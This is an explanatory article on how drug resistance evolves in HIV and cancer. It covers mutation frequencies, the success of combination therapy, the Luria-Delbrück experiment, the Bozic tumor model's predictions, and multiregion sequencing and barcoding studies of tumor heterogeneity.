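The table covers only mutants that acquire all their changes in a single replication, but a virus can also collect them one at a time. If two different viruses infect the same cell, reverse transcriptase can later join parts of both genomes, as *Comparison of the Mechanisms of Drug Resistance among HIV, Hepatitis B, and Hepatitis C* explains. Double and triple mutants can therefore build up over years of untreated infection.

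How many build up depends on how much the mutations slow the virus. New mutants keep appearing, but the faster-growing normal virus keeps displacing them. Zanini and colleagues use a simple formula for the point where the two processes balance:

frequency of the mutant = mutation rate ÷ fitness cost

Suppose a resistance mutation arises at a rate of about 10⁻⁵ a day and slows growth by 10 percent a day. One infected cell in 10⁴ will then carry it. If mutations occur independently and their reductions in growth add up, one cell in 10⁸ will carry a particular pair and one in 10¹² a particular set of three. A patient with 10⁸ infected cells would then have about 10,000 cells with the single mutation and perhaps one with the pair. Only about one such patient in 10,000 would have a cell with all three.

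If each mutation reduces the virus's fitness by only 1 percent, the frequencies of single, double and triple mutants rise to 10⁻³, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹, and one patient in ten would have a triple mutant. The simulation in *Optimal Timing and Duration of Induction Therapy for HIV-1 Infection* produced the same three frequencies under deliberately cautious assumptions, with triple mutants usually present soon after infection. They were usually absent under less cautious assumptions.

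Evidence from patients suggests that most resistance mutations substantially reduce the virus's fitness. In the ten patients that Zanini and colleagues studied, most known resistance mutations were either undetectable or present in only a few people. There are exceptions, such as M184I, a mutation that causes resistance to the drug lamivudine. *Dynamics of HIV-1 Quasispecies* found it in four of five untreated patients, though only in around one virus in a thousand or fewer.

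### What happened with one, two and three drugs

About a thousand new copies of any single mutant arise every day, so a drug that one mutation can defeat should fail quickly when given alone. When the first HIV drugs were given alone, resistance evolved in nearly all patients within six months and sometimes within weeks, according to Feder, Harper and colleagues (2021) in *Understanding patterns of HIV multi-drug resistance through models of temporal and spatial drug heterogeneity*. In one patient they describe, who took zidovudine, the first approved HIV drug, the virus fell below the detectable level and began to return at week 16.

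Early HIV treatment worked better with two drugs than with one, and better still with three. ACTG 320, a US trial published in 1997, compared zidovudine and lamivudine with the same pair plus indinavir, a protease inhibitor. Over about nine months, 11 percent of patients on two drugs developed AIDS or died, compared with 6 percent on three. The patients had already taken zidovudine, so many probably carried virus resistant to it and effectively had one fewer working drug.

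By 1996, three-drug combinations were reducing HIV in patients' blood to undetectable levels and keeping it there, according to the National Academies' *Codevelopment of Therapies for HIV as a Model*. These combinations soon became standard treatment.

Some newer regimens need only two drugs. The GEMINI-1 and GEMINI-2 trials, published in 2019, compared a two-drug regimen of lamivudine and dolutegravir, an integrase inhibitor, with a three-drug regimen in more than 1,400 previously untreated patients. After 48 weeks, 91 percent of patients on two drugs and 93 percent on three had fewer than 50 copies of viral RNA per milliliter of blood. No patient whose treatment had failed by then had developed resistance. The trials excluded people with very high viral loads or known major resistance mutations, in whom two drugs would be most likely to fail.

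These results are hard to explain by counting mutations alone, since resistance should evolve far more easily against two drugs than against three. The strength of the drugs also matters.

### How strongly the drugs suppress the virus

In an untreated patient, each infected cell leads to about eight new infections when uninfected cells are plentiful. Researchers call this number R₀. Treatment must bring the number of new infections per infected cell below one for the infection to shrink. With an R₀ of 8, drugs must block more than 87.5 percent of new infections (1 − 1/8). Estimates of R₀ range from 2 to 25, and Hill and colleagues conclude that treatment should block at least 95 percent.

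HIV drugs can do far more than this. Hill and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers exposed CD4 T cells from healthy donors to a virus that could infect only once and made infected cells glow. By counting glowing cells with and without a drug, the researchers could measure inhibition over a very wide range. The results fit the equation

fraction of infections not blocked = 1 ÷ (1 + (D/IC₅₀)ᵐ)

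where D is the drug concentration, IC₅₀ is the concentration that blocks half of infections, and m is the slope, which measures how steeply the effect rises with dose. The slope is about 1 for integrase inhibitors and for nucleoside drugs, which include zidovudine and lamivudine and give reverse transcriptase faulty building blocks. For protease inhibitors it ranges from about 2 to 4.5.

A steep slope makes a high dose much more effective. At 100 times the IC₅₀, a drug with a slope of 1 lets through about one infection in a hundred, while a drug with a slope of 3 lets through about one in a million. Doctors use HIV drugs at concentrations well above the IC₅₀, as *The Antiviral Activity of Approved and Novel Drugs against HIV-1 Mutations* notes.

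This spare strength can hold back partly resistant virus. Suppose a mutation raises the IC₅₀ tenfold, so that the same dose is only 10 times the IC₅₀. A drug with a slope of 1 then lets through one infection in 11, which reduces an R₀ of 8 to 0.73, so the mutant can't spread even without a second drug. If the mutation raises the IC₅₀ a hundredfold, half of infections get through and each infected cell leads to four more. A second drug that lets through one infection in a hundred would bring that down to 0.04, if the two drugs act independently.

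Some pairs of HIV drugs block more or fewer infections than their separate effects predict. But Hill and colleagues report that a combination's total inhibition, as measured in the laboratory, correlates strongly with its performance in trials.

Strong suppression also reduces the supply of new mutants. If treatment cuts new infections from 10⁸ a day to 10⁴, a given single mutant arises once every ten days instead of a thousand times a day. *Standing Genetic Variation and the Evolution of Drug Resistance in HIV* suggests that this may be the main benefit of combination therapy, because when treatment fails, the virus often has only one resistance mutation.

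The success of dolutegravir and lamivudine fits this account. Dolutegravir is potent and keeps much of its effect against most single mutations, so a virus usually needs several to resist it. Two drugs can then be as hard to resist as three weaker ones.

Hoopes and colleagues saw a similar effect of dose in influenza virus grown in the laboratory. At concentrations that patients can reach, amantadine-resistant virus became the majority whether amantadine was used alone or with oseltamivir. Adding a third drug, ribavirin, prevented this. At three times those concentrations, amantadine and oseltamivir suppressed resistance without ribavirin.

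### Other reasons the treatment works

HIV has only a few enzymes, and human cells don't rely on them, so drugs can block these enzymes almost completely while doing relatively little damage to the patient. Some older HIV drugs had serious side effects, but many people can now take HIV drugs every day for life. Cancer drugs usually have a much narrower margin between an effective dose and a harmful one.

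Different classes of HIV drug also fail for different reasons. Feder and colleagues note that a single mutation doesn't make the virus resistant to several classes, so resistance to each class arises roughly independently, as the multiplication rule requires. This independence can fail within a class. M184V, the main mutation behind lamivudine resistance, also gives some resistance to abacavir, another nucleoside drug. Carl Dieffenbach, who directed the AIDS division of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, advised in the National Academies report that combinations should attack at least two steps in the viral life cycle. Drugs that act on the same step tend to have overlapping side effects and may interfere with each other.

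The drugs also don't have to kill infected cells, because these cells survive for only about a day after they begin to produce virus. Once treatment prevents new infections, the amount of virus in the blood falls by more than half each day at first. It then falls more slowly and becomes undetectable by standard tests after three to six months.

### Where triple therapy falls short

Treatment doesn't cure HIV because some infected cells carry dormant viral DNA that the drugs don't affect, and the infection returns from these cells if the patient stops treatment.

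Resistance also remained common in the early years of triple therapy. Feder and colleagues reanalyzed a trial in which 327 patients took lamivudine, stavudine and the protease inhibitor nelfinavir. Within two years, 79 of them, or 24 percent, had resistant virus. About half of these cases appeared in the second year, so mutants that existed before treatment can't explain all of them.

The virus resisted one drug in 35 patients, in every case lamivudine. It resisted two in 36 patients, nearly always lamivudine and nelfinavir, and all three in only eight. If only triple mutants could grow, nearly all of the resistant virus should have resisted all three drugs. Instead, it had apparently become resistant to one drug after another, in a fairly predictable order.

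Feder and colleagues examined viral sequences from 6,717 people with detectable virus on triple therapy and found many viruses with only one or two resistance mutations. They also followed 2,692 people in British Columbia who had begun triple therapy between 1996 and 2005. The yearly risk of resistance fell over time but was still above zero after five years or more.

Missed doses are one possible explanation. Lamivudine stays active in the body longer than nelfinavir or stavudine, so for a time it may be the only drug working in a patient who misses doses. Virus that resists lamivudine can then multiply, and it needs only one more mutation to resist a second drug.

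Feder and colleagues tested this idea by simulating 1,500 patients who missed doses at different rates. Resistance arose one mutation at a time, with lamivudine failing first, as in the trial. But among simulated patients without resistance after the first year, 95.3 percent kept the virus suppressed for all ten years, so the model does not explain the continuing risk in British Columbia. Some later cases may arise in parts of the body that only one drug reaches, where the virus can become resistant to that drug first.

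Both explanations imply that the best way to protect a long-lasting drug is to improve its partners. In the same trial, another 326 patients took boosted lopinavir instead of nelfinavir, with the same lamivudine and stavudine. Boosted lopinavir lasts longer than nelfinavir and penetrates the body better. Only 19 of these patients (6 percent) developed resistance within two years.

### Should cancer treatment follow HIV?

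Christoph Bock and Thomas Lengauer argued in 2012 that HIV treatment is a model for treating cancer. Both diseases involve large, varied populations in which resistant members outgrow the rest under treatment. When HIV becomes resistant, doctors can sequence the virus and use its mutations to predict which of several hundred possible combinations will work best. Bock and Lengauer proposed designing and testing drug combinations for individual cancer patients in a similar way.

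In a related argument, Langhammer (2013), in *Rationale for the design of an oncology trial*, proposed that doctors combine several targeted drugs for lung cancer patients who had run out of options, because HIV and tumors evolve in similar ways. This similarity is a reason to run a trial, but it can't show that such a regimen would work or that patients could tolerate it.

The HIV method depends on features of the virus that cancer mostly lacks. HIV's genome has about 10,000 letters. Zanini and colleagues found that a given mutation tends to harm the virus to a similar degree in different patients, so doctors can learn much about one patient's virus from another's. The human genome has about three billion letters, and the mutations that drive cancer differ widely between patients.

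Doctors can also track HIV more easily than cancer. Infected cells release virus into the blood, so a routine blood test shows within weeks whether treatment is working. Gary Nabel, then a leading HIV vaccine researcher, called this clear marker the fundamental scientific difference between HIV and cancer, according to the National Academies report. He thought it had helped researchers develop drugs against several viral targets because everyone could judge the drugs by the same measure.

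Cancer cells are also harder to eliminate by blocking growth. An HIV-infected cell that produces virus soon dies, so preventing new infections is enough to eliminate most of these cells. A cancer cell that stops dividing, however, may survive for a long time and then start dividing again. Even if a combination stops every cancer cell from dividing, the patient may therefore have to take it for years, at doses that healthy cells can withstand.

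## Cell numbers and the odds of resistance before treatment

A cancer cell copies each letter of its DNA about ten thousand times more accurately than HIV copies its genes. But a patient with advanced cancer may have 100 billion cancer cells, and producing them takes far more than 100 billion cell divisions. Some of those divisions create resistant cells years before the patient takes any drug. Researchers can use mathematical models to estimate how many resistant cells there are and predict whether two drugs given together could still clear the disease.

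### An experiment with bacteria

The reasoning behind these models comes from the study of bacteria. When a virus infects a culture of *E. coli*, the cloudy liquid clears as the bacteria die, then often turns cloudy again as resistant bacteria multiply. In the early 1940s biologists disagreed about where the resistant bacteria came from. Either contact with the virus made a few bacteria resistant, or a few had already mutated and the virus killed the rest.

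In *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance* (1943), Luria and Delbrück realized that the two explanations predict different patterns. If contact with the virus causes resistance, every bacterium has the same small chance of surviving, so similar cultures should contain similar numbers of survivors. If resistance comes from earlier mutations, the number of survivors depends on when those mutations happened. A mutation in the last round of division leaves one resistant bacterium, but a mutation ten rounds earlier leaves about a thousand.

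Luria and Delbrück grew 87 small cultures of bacteria and exposed each one to a virus. The cultures had an average of 28.6 survivors, but 29 had none and four had more than 200. Several samples from a single culture varied no more than chance would produce, so sampling error could not explain the large differences between cultures. Those differences showed that the mutations had arisen before the bacteria were exposed to the virus.

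Luria and Delbrück compared the result to a slot machine, where most players win less than the average and a rare jackpot makes up the difference. They also estimated the number of mutations from the share of cultures with no resistant bacteria. If mutations occur at random, with an average of m per culture, the share of cultures with no mutations is e⁻ᵐ. A third of the cultures had no resistant bacteria, so m was about 1.1. About one mutation per culture had therefore produced an average of nearly 29 resistant bacteria.

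Natalia Komarova and Dominik Wodarz applied this kind of reasoning to targeted cancer drugs in 2005. According to the 2006 review *Mathematical models of targeted cancer therapy*, they found that resistance arises mainly before treatment starts. They also found that combinations have less of an advantage over single drugs in cancers whose cells divide and die quickly.

### A model of birth, death and mutation

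*Evolutionary dynamics of cancer in response to targeted combination therapy* (Bozic, Reiter and colleagues, 2013) presents the most detailed of these early models for solid tumors. The model starts with a single cancer cell that is sensitive to both drugs. Each cell divides or dies at random, at fixed average rates, and each division has a tiny chance of producing a resistant cell. Treatment begins when the tumor reaches a certain size. From then on, cells sensitive to at least one of the drugs die faster than they divide, while cells resistant to both divide and die at the same rates as before.

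The growth rates came from 20 melanoma patients who took vemurafenib. Doctors measured 21 of their tumors twice before treatment, and these grew by about 1 percent a day, which doubles a tumor in ten weeks. An earlier study estimated that a melanoma cell divides about once every seven days, or 0.14 times a day. Since the tumors grew by only 0.01 a day, their cells must have died at a rate of 0.13 a day. During treatment, the median tumor shrank by about 3 percent a day.

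| Symbol | Meaning | Usual value |
|---|---|---|
| M | number of cancer cells when treatment starts | 10⁹ to 10¹¹ |
| u | chance that a division mutates one particular DNA letter | 10⁻⁹ |
| s | chance that one cell's descendants do not all die out, equal to 1 − (death rate ÷ division rate) | 1/14, or about 0.07 |
| n₁, n₂ | number of different mutations that cause resistance to drug 1 only, or to drug 2 only | 50 each |
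| n₁₂ | number of different mutations that each cause resistance to both drugs | 0 or 1 |

The figure of 50 is a rough estimate from earlier studies of how cancers had become resistant to targeted drugs.

### How many resistant cells a tumor contains

The model first needs the average fraction of cells that carry one particular mutation, written μ:

μ = (u ÷ s) × ln(M × s)

where ln is the natural logarithm. This is the daily rate of mutation multiplied by the age of the tumor. At a growth rate of 0.01 a day, a tumor takes about 1,800 days, or five years, to reach a billion cells. Each day 14 percent of the cells divide, and one division in a billion produces the mutation, so the fraction rises by 0.14 × 10⁻⁹ a day. After 1,800 days it reaches about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, or one cell in four million.

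The average number of resistant cells is then approximately

- M × n₁ × μ for drug 1 alone
- M × n₁₂ × μ for both drugs, if at least one mutation causes cross-resistance
- M × n₁ × n₂ × μ² for both drugs, if no mutation does

| | 10⁹ cells | 10¹¹ cells |
|---|---|---|
| Resistant to one drug | 12,700 | 1.6 million |
| Resistant to both, with one cross-resistance mutation | 250 | 32,000 |
| Resistant to both, with none | 0.16 | 25 |

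A billion cells weigh about a gram, and 10¹¹ weigh about 100 grams.

The bottom row again follows from the multiplication rule. In the smaller tumor, about one cell in 80,000 resists each drug, so about one in six billion resists both. A single cross-resistance mutation, at just one of the 6.6 billion DNA letters in a human cell, raises the number of doubly resistant cells about 1,600-fold. The fifty separate mutations for each drug then account for very few of these cells, because a cell is much more likely to have one mutation than two.

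An average of 25 doubly resistant cells suggests that two independent drugs would nearly always fail against the larger tumor. But most such tumors contain no doubly resistant cells at all. The chance of having none is

exp[M × u² × 2n₁n₂ × ln(s) × ln(M × s) ÷ (s × (1 − s))]

which is 64 percent for 10¹¹ cells and 99.6 percent for 10⁹. (The exponent is negative because s is less than 1.) As in the bacterial cultures, a few jackpots pull up the average. The 36 percent of larger tumors that do contain doubly resistant cells have about 70 each on average, because in some of them the second mutation happened early and the cell had time to multiply.

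### Why some resistant cells don't matter

Even a tumor that contains a doubly resistant cell may not return, because that cell can die by chance like any other. In this model, the descendants of 13 out of 14 new mutants eventually die out.

If 13 of every 14 new cells are offset by deaths, a tumor needs about 14 billion divisions to reach a billion cells. If a single possible mutation makes a cell resistant to both drugs in a combination, and it arises about once per billion divisions, it will have occurred about 14 times by then. On average, one of those mutants will have founded a lasting line of descendants.

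Treatment adds to the risk because sensitive cells keep dividing while the tumor shrinks. If the tumor shrinks by 3 percent a day, these cells divide about 4.7 billion more times before they disappear, which adds 0.33 lasting resistant lines on average. This brings the average to 1.33 per tumor, and the chance of having none is e⁻¹·³³, or 26 percent. Two drugs given together would eradicate about a quarter of these tumors, even when a single mutation can confer resistance to both.

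Faster shrinkage leaves less time for new mutations. By the same formula, the chance of eradication is 14 percent if the tumor shrinks by 1 percent a day and 32 percent if it shrinks by 7 percent a day. Whether the drugs kill cells or stop them from dividing makes less difference. Bozic and colleagues estimate the chance at 26 percent for drugs that kill cells and 29 percent for drugs that block division, if both shrink the tumor equally fast.

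A single drug has almost no chance of eradicating a detectable tumor. With 50 possible resistance mutations, a billion-cell tumor will produce about 67 lasting lines of resistant cells. Even at 63 million cells, roughly the smallest tumor a scan can detect, the chance of eradication is about 1.5 percent. A small tumor may still vanish from scans for years while its few resistant cells multiply. This could explain some complete responses to melanoma drugs that later ended in relapse.

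### Predictions for 22 patients

Most people with advanced cancer have several metastases, the tumors that form where the cancer has spread, and a cure requires eradicating all of them. Bozic and colleagues therefore measured every metastasis visible on the scans of 22 patients of the kind who enter clinical trials. Seven had pancreatic cancer, seven colorectal cancer and eight melanoma. Each patient had between 1 and 30 metastases and a total of about 10⁹ to 3 × 10¹¹ cancer cells.

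The table gives the predicted chance that treatment fails to eradicate the cancer in six of these patients.

| Cancer | Metastases | Cancer cells | One drug | Two drugs, one cross-resistance mutation | Two drugs, no cross-resistance mutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic | 18 | 2.6 × 10¹¹ | 100% | 100% | 28.3% |
| Colon | 21 | 1.0 × 10¹¹ | 100% | 100% | 12.8% |
| Colon | 14 | 5.4 × 10¹⁰ | 100% | 100% | 6.8% |
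| Melanoma | 7 | 2.2 × 10¹⁰ | 100% | 100% | 2.8% |
| Colon | 3 | 1.6 × 10⁹ | 100% | 88.1% | 0.2% |
| Pancreatic | 1 | 8.5 × 10⁸ | 100% | 67.7% | 0.1% |

One drug fails in all 22 patients. Two drugs would be expected to fail in only about two of them if no single mutation confers resistance to both drugs. If even one such mutation is possible, the expected number of cures is less than one, and only the three patients with the fewest cancer cells have any real chance of being cured.

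A third drug helps only if it is independent too. If all three drugs were fully independent, an average of 0.0004 cells out of 10¹¹ would be resistant to all of them. But if one mutation causes resistance to all three, Bozic and colleagues expect cancers of the usual size to return as they do with two drugs.

### Two drugs together or in turn

Doctors often give targeted drugs one after another, switching when the cancer returns. Bozic and colleagues simulated this approach and giving two drugs together for a tumor of a billion cells. In the sequential simulations, the second drug started when the tumor had grown back to its original size.

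| | Eradicated with both drugs together | Eradicated with one drug after the other |
|---|---|---|
| No cross-resistance mutation | 99.9% | 0% |
| One cross-resistance mutation | 26.3% | 0% |

Sequential treatment fails even when no single mutation causes resistance to both drugs, because the regrown tumor already contains thousands of cells that resist both.

Timing matters much more in the model than it did in the cetuximab trials, where it made little difference to survival. But the model considers only whether treatment eradicates the cancer, which neither schedule did in most of the trial patients. If two drugs have little chance of curing anyone, giving them together loses most of its theoretical advantage over giving them one after the other.

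### Cell turnover and the cost of resistance

Two tumors of the same size can have gone through very different numbers of cell divisions. When cells die almost as fast as they divide, a tumor needs about 100 billion divisions to reach a billion cells if its cells divide every day, compared with about 14 billion if they divide every week.

Faster cell turnover doesn't change the chance that a single cross-resistance mutation makes treatment fail. More mutants arise, but a correspondingly larger share die out, so the chance of failure against a billion-cell tumor stays at 74 percent. But resistance that requires two separate mutations becomes much more likely, because the tumor holds about six times as many singly resistant cells that could acquire the second mutation. For a tumor of 10¹¹ cells, the chance that two independent drugs fail rises from 12 percent to 53 percent. Among the 22 patients,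 the expected failure rate is 37 percent. Komarova and Wodarz had reached a similar conclusion about fast turnover.

Such fast turnover may be unrealistic in a large tumor. In *Neutral evolution of drug resistant colorectal cancer cell populations*, Blagoev, Wilkerson and colleagues (2017) considered a tumor that doubles in 60 days but would double in four if none of its cells died. To grow from half a kilogram to a kilogram, it would have to produce about eight kilograms of new cells. They estimated that the patient would need about 1,000 extra kilocalories a day to support that growth. In Bozic's fast-turnover case, the same growth would require about 50 kilograms of new cells.

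Resistance may also slow a cancer cell's growth, as it often slows the replication of HIV. When Bozic and colleagues reduced net growth by 10 percent for each resistance mutation, the failure rate of two independent drugs against 10¹¹ fast-dividing cells fell from 53 percent to 32 percent. For cells with ordinary turnover, it fell from 12 percent to 6 percent. The failure rate barely changed when a single mutation could cause resistance to both drugs.

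The effect is modest because tumors grow slowly. A 10 percent reduction in growth rate means that resistant cells grow by 0.9 percent a day instead of 1 percent, a difference of 0.1 percentage points. In the earlier HIV example, a resistant virus lost 10 percent a day, a hundred times as much. Nonresistant cancer cells would need years to crowd out the resistant ones.

### What the numbers can and can't explain

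The model accounts well for the failure of single drugs. It also gives a rough estimate of when relapse occurs, since the number of resistant cells grows by 1 percent a day while the number of sensitive cells falls by 3 percent. If a tumor starts with 10¹¹ cells, of which 1.6 million resist the drug, the total stops falling after about 10 months.

If one possible mutation makes cells resistant to both drugs, only about 32,000 cells resist both at the start, and the total number of cancer cells stops falling after about 13 months. Combining BRAF and MEK inhibitors produced a gain of about this size in the COMBI trials, extending median progression-free survival by two to four months. This doesn't prove cross-resistance, because independent action could also produce a gain of a few months.

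If the two drugs were independent, however, the model predicts that they would eradicate the cancer in about 20 of the 22 patients. In the pooled COMBI trials, only 19 percent of patients on both drugs were free of progression at five years, and many of those patients were probably still taking the drugs. Cell numbers alone can't explain a gap this large, so either the drugs are not independent or the model leaves out something important.

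### Evidence from colorectal cancer

If resistance exists before treatment, doctors should be able to find traces of it. Luis Diaz of Johns Hopkins and colleagues looked for them in the blood of 24 colorectal cancer patients who took panitumumab, the antibody against EGFR. None of their tumors had detectable KRAS mutations at the start, which keep the growth signal on even when the drug blocks EGFR.

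*Mutations in KRAS lead to acquired resistance to anti-EGFR therapy* (Sansom, 2012) describes how Diaz's team found that nine of the 24 patients developed detectable KRAS mutations in their blood, generally five to six months after treatment began. Three of the nine had more than one such mutation, and one of these had four. The team then used the growth rate of each tumor to test whether the mutation could have arisen after the first dose. In every case the mutation almost certainly existed before treatment, because a single new mutant cell would have had too little time to multiply.

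The similar timing fits this explanation. Bert Vogelstein, who worked on the study, told The Oncology Pharmacist that the time to relapse depends simply on how long the mutant cells take to multiply. If resistance arose from a chance mutation during treatment, the time to relapse should vary more.

Blagoev and colleagues reanalyzed data from the same patients and disagreed, concluding that KRAS mutants had not driven the relapses and that cells without the mutation were also resisting the drug. Tumors had shrunk at nearly the same rate in patients with and without detectable KRAS mutations, and they grew back at nearly the same rate too (0.0019 and 0.0021 a day, respectively).

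KRAS mutations can't be the whole explanation, since 15 of the 24 patients had none that Diaz could detect. But their comparison doesn't rule out resistance before treatment. Tumors without KRAS mutations may have carried other resistance mutations that let them grow just as fast. A moderate difference in growth could also go unnoticed with only nine patients in one group.

More direct evidence comes from tumor samples taken before treatment. *Acquired RAS or EGFR mutations and duration of response to EGFR blockade* (2016) reports that some colorectal tumors already contained small groups of cells with RAS mutations. It found no mutations in these samples in the outer part of EGFR, which also cause resistance to antibodies that block EGFR. The EGFR mutations appeared in patients' blood later than the RAS mutations and were more common in patients who had responded well for longer. The EGFR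 mutants may have arisen during treatment, or they may have been too rare to detect beforehand.

Laboratory work suggests that resistant cells can exist before treatment or form during it. Sansom also describes an experiment in which Alberto Bardelli's group in Turin grew colorectal cancer cells in cetuximab until resistant cells took over. A very small share of the original cells already carried some of the same KRAS changes, but the researchers found one mutation only in the resistant cells. The 2025 review *Anti-EGFR Therapy in Metastatic Colorectal Cancer* likewise attributes relapse to both kinds of resistant cells.

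### How far to trust the model

The journal eLife published its reviewers' questions alongside the model. In *Decision letter*, Bergstrom asked whether rates from melanoma patients apply to other cancers, and what would happen if cells did not divide every seven days. Bozic and colleagues replied that their main conclusions hold for division times from 1 to 14 days.

Colorectal measurements collected by Blagoev and colleagues provide a separate check. These tumors took a median of 6.8 months to double, about three times as long as the melanomas. But their cells also divided more slowly, and would have needed about 20 days to double if none had died. These two differences nearly cancel out in the formula, which gives about 9,600 cells resistant to one drug in a billion-cell tumor, compared with 12,700 for melanoma.

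The reviewers also pointed out that solid tumors don't grow evenly. The model assumes steady exponential growth, but cells in crowded regions with little oxygen may divide less and die more. If crowding raises the death rate, the tumor needs more divisions to reach the same size, so doubly resistant cells will be more common than the model predicts.

In some cancers, only a minority of cells, called cancer stem cells, may be able to regrow the tumor. That would make treatment easier, because if stem cells make up 0.1 percent of the total, resistance is only about a thousandth as likely. But Bozic and colleagues note that stem cells usually make up more than 5 percent of a solid tumor, and sometimes close to 100 percent, and that other cancer cells can turn into stem cells.

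The mutation rate matters most for independent drugs, because their failure requires two mutations. If the rate were ten times higher, the share of billion-cell tumors with a doubly resistant cell would rise from 0.4 percent to about 30 percent. The effect would be the same if each drug had 500 resistance mutations instead of 50. With either change, nearly every tumor of 10¹¹ cells would contain a doubly resistant cell.

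Both figures could be too low. The model includes only changes to single DNA letters, but some of Bardelli's resistant cells had extra copies of the whole KRAS gene. The mutation rate may also vary. *What is mutation?*, a review of research since Luria and Delbrück, describes how stress can increase mutation in bacteria and reports similar mechanisms in human cells. *Characteristics and molecular mechanism of drug-tolerant cells in cancer* (2023) reports that colorectal cancer cells that survived targeted drugs in the laboratory repaired their DNA less well. Such cells would produce more mutants during treatment than the model predicts.

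Another assumption of the model is that a cell can become resistant only by mutating. If many cells can survive both drugs for a while by changing their behavior, the number of doubly resistant mutants at the start of treatment no longer determines the odds of relapse.

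## Genetic differences within one patient's cancer

Researchers have studied how many kinds of resistance one patient's cancer contains, and whether cells in the liver resist a drug in the same way as those in the brain, because an estimate of the number of resistant cells shows neither. They have sequenced many pieces of the same cancer, tagged cancer cells and followed them through treatment, and examined tumors after patients died. They have found resistant clones that existed before treatment, and often several kinds of resistance in one patient.

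### Sequencing many pieces of one cancer

Doctors usually learn about a cancer's mutations from a biopsy, a small sample of one tumor. Gerlinger, Rowan and colleagues tested how much a single sample misses in *Intratumor Heterogeneity and Branched Evolution Revealed by Multiregion Sequencing* (2012). They studied four patients with advanced kidney cancer who took everolimus, a drug that blocks the growth protein mTOR. For the first patient, they compared the protein-coding DNA in 12 samples from the kidney tumor and its metastases.

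Of the 128 mutations the researchers counted, 40 were present in every sample, 59 in several and 29 in only one. A single biopsy showed 70 mutations on average, or about 55 percent of the total. Some of these differences could have appeared because the researchers missed mutations that were present, so they sequenced two of the samples again in much greater depth. They found only two mutations they had missed.

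Because cells pass on their mutations, the pattern can also be used to draw the cancer's family tree. Mutations present in every sample belong to the trunk, and later ones to the branches. In this patient, one branch had led to the metastases and another to most of the kidney tumor. Both branches existed before the patient took everolimus. Three different mutations had separately damaged the same gene, SETD2, in three parts of the tree. Most of the kidney tumor also had a mutation that kept mTOR, the protein everolimus targets, switched on, but the metastases did not.

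In a follow-up study of ten kidney cancers, an average of more than two-thirds of driver mutations, which help a cancer grow, were missing from some part of the tumor. But all ten cancers had lost the protective gene VHL in the trunk, according to the review *Dissecting cancer evolution at the macro-heterogeneity and micro-heterogeneity scale*. A drug aimed at a change in the trunk has a target in nearly every cancer cell, but one aimed at a branch can reach only part of the cancer.

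The findings on drug targets are more encouraging in lung cancer. TRACERx, a British study that follows patients from surgery onward, first sequenced 327 pieces of 100 early lung tumors. Driver mutations in EGFR, MET and BRAF were almost always in the trunk, according to *Advances in molecular pathology and therapy of non-small cell lung cancer*. The study later grew to 1,644 pieces from 421 patients. *Molecular Residual Disease in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* reports that, of the 126 patients whose cancer had spread, a third had a metastasis with a driver mutation that was absent from the original tumor.

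*Evolutionary characterization of lung cancer metastasis* (Hessey, Bunkum and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest TRACERx results, which follow the disease until death. The study combined 501 samples from 24 patients, taken during surgery, later biopsies and autopsies. A typical metastasis contained seven genetically distinct clones, and 79 percent of metastases had at least one clone found in no other metastasis.

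The amount of diversity found depended heavily on how many samples were taken. One study, with an average of 16 metastasis samples per patient, identified a median of 28 clones per patient that were present only in metastases. Earlier TRACERx work, with an average of 1.7 metastasis samples per patient, had found 2.5.

Some of this diversity comes from the way the cancers spread. In 15 of the 24 patients, more than one clone had left the original tumor and formed metastases. About 60 percent of all the metastases came from another metastasis. Treatment also added mutations. In 9 of the 14 patients who had received platinum chemotherapy, clones found only in metastases had the recognizable pattern of DNA damage that the drug leaves.

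A cancer can have many clones without having many ways to resist a drug, because most mutations have no effect on treatment. Hessey and colleagues found 196 driver mutations, of which about half were in the trunk and 27 percent were only in metastases. None of those found only in metastases was a target for an approved lung cancer drug.

Patients also differ greatly in how much their metastases vary. In *Cell-free DNA captures tumor heterogeneity and driver alterations in rapid autopsies*, Pereira, Chen and colleagues (2021) sequenced 97 metastases from ten patients who had died of breast, bile duct or lung cancer. In five of the ten, every metastasis had the same driver changes. In one woman with breast cancer, all the metastases had a mutation known to cause resistance to hormone treatment by keeping the estrogen receptor active without estrogen, so a single biopsy would have found it.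 But in one patient with bile duct cancer, most driver changes were missing from at least one metastasis.

### Following tagged cells through treatment

Ordinary sequencing can't reliably detect a clone that makes up less than about 0.1 percent of a sample. In a billion-cell tumor, a clone of nearly a million cells could therefore go unnoticed.

In *Studying clonal dynamics in response to cancer therapy using high-complexity barcoding*, Bhang, Ruddy and colleagues (2015) got around this by tagging cells before treatment. They used a virus to insert a short DNA sequence, or barcode, into each of about a million lung cancer cells. Each cell passed its barcode on to its descendants. The researchers let the cells multiply, divided them among several dishes and treated every dish with the same drug.

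The same barcodes should survive across dishes if resistance existed before treatment, but different ones should survive in each dish if it arose by chance during treatment. Luria and Delbrück had inferred the timing of mutations from the number of survivors, but barcodes also show which cells the survivors came from.

CAP Today's *Molecular pathology selected abstracts* (2015) reports that in eight dishes treated with the EGFR inhibitor erlotinib, 90 percent of the barcodes that became more common did so in more than one dish, and 40 percent did so in all eight. About one in 2,000 of the original cells was therefore already resistant.

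The researchers then added crizotinib, which blocks MET, a receptor that some lung cancers use to bypass EGFR. Only cells with five of the barcodes survived both drugs, representing 0.0005 percent of the original cells. The cells that survived erlotinib alone had extra copies of the MET gene, but those that survived both drugs did not. Most of the resistant cells relied on the same bypass, so adding one drug removed about 99 percent of them.

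Bhang and colleagues saw this as support for giving combinations from the start, with drugs chosen so that resistance to them doesn't overlap. But their second drug also left a few survivors. If the same fraction survived in a tumor of a billion cells, 5,000 cells would remain. That number is only an illustration, because cells that have grown in dishes for years may differ from those in a patient.

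### Old and new copies of the same mutation

The T790M mutation appears in 50 to 60 percent of lung cancers that become resistant to older EGFR inhibitors. *Tumor cells can follow distinct evolutionary paths to become resistant* (Hata, Niederst and colleagues, 2016) investigated whether the mutation exists before treatment or arises during it.

Researchers divided a line of lung cancer cells into more than 1,200 pools of 5,000 cells and treated them with the EGFR inhibitor gefitinib. After two weeks, 5 to 10 percent of the pools contained a fast-growing colony, while the rest contained only a few surviving cells. All 50 of the colonies they tested had the resistance mutation T790M, and they estimated that one cell in every 25,000 to 50,000 had carried it before treatment. A barcoding experiment confirmed that resistant cells existed before treatment, since more than half of the surviving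 barcodes appeared in all five dishes.

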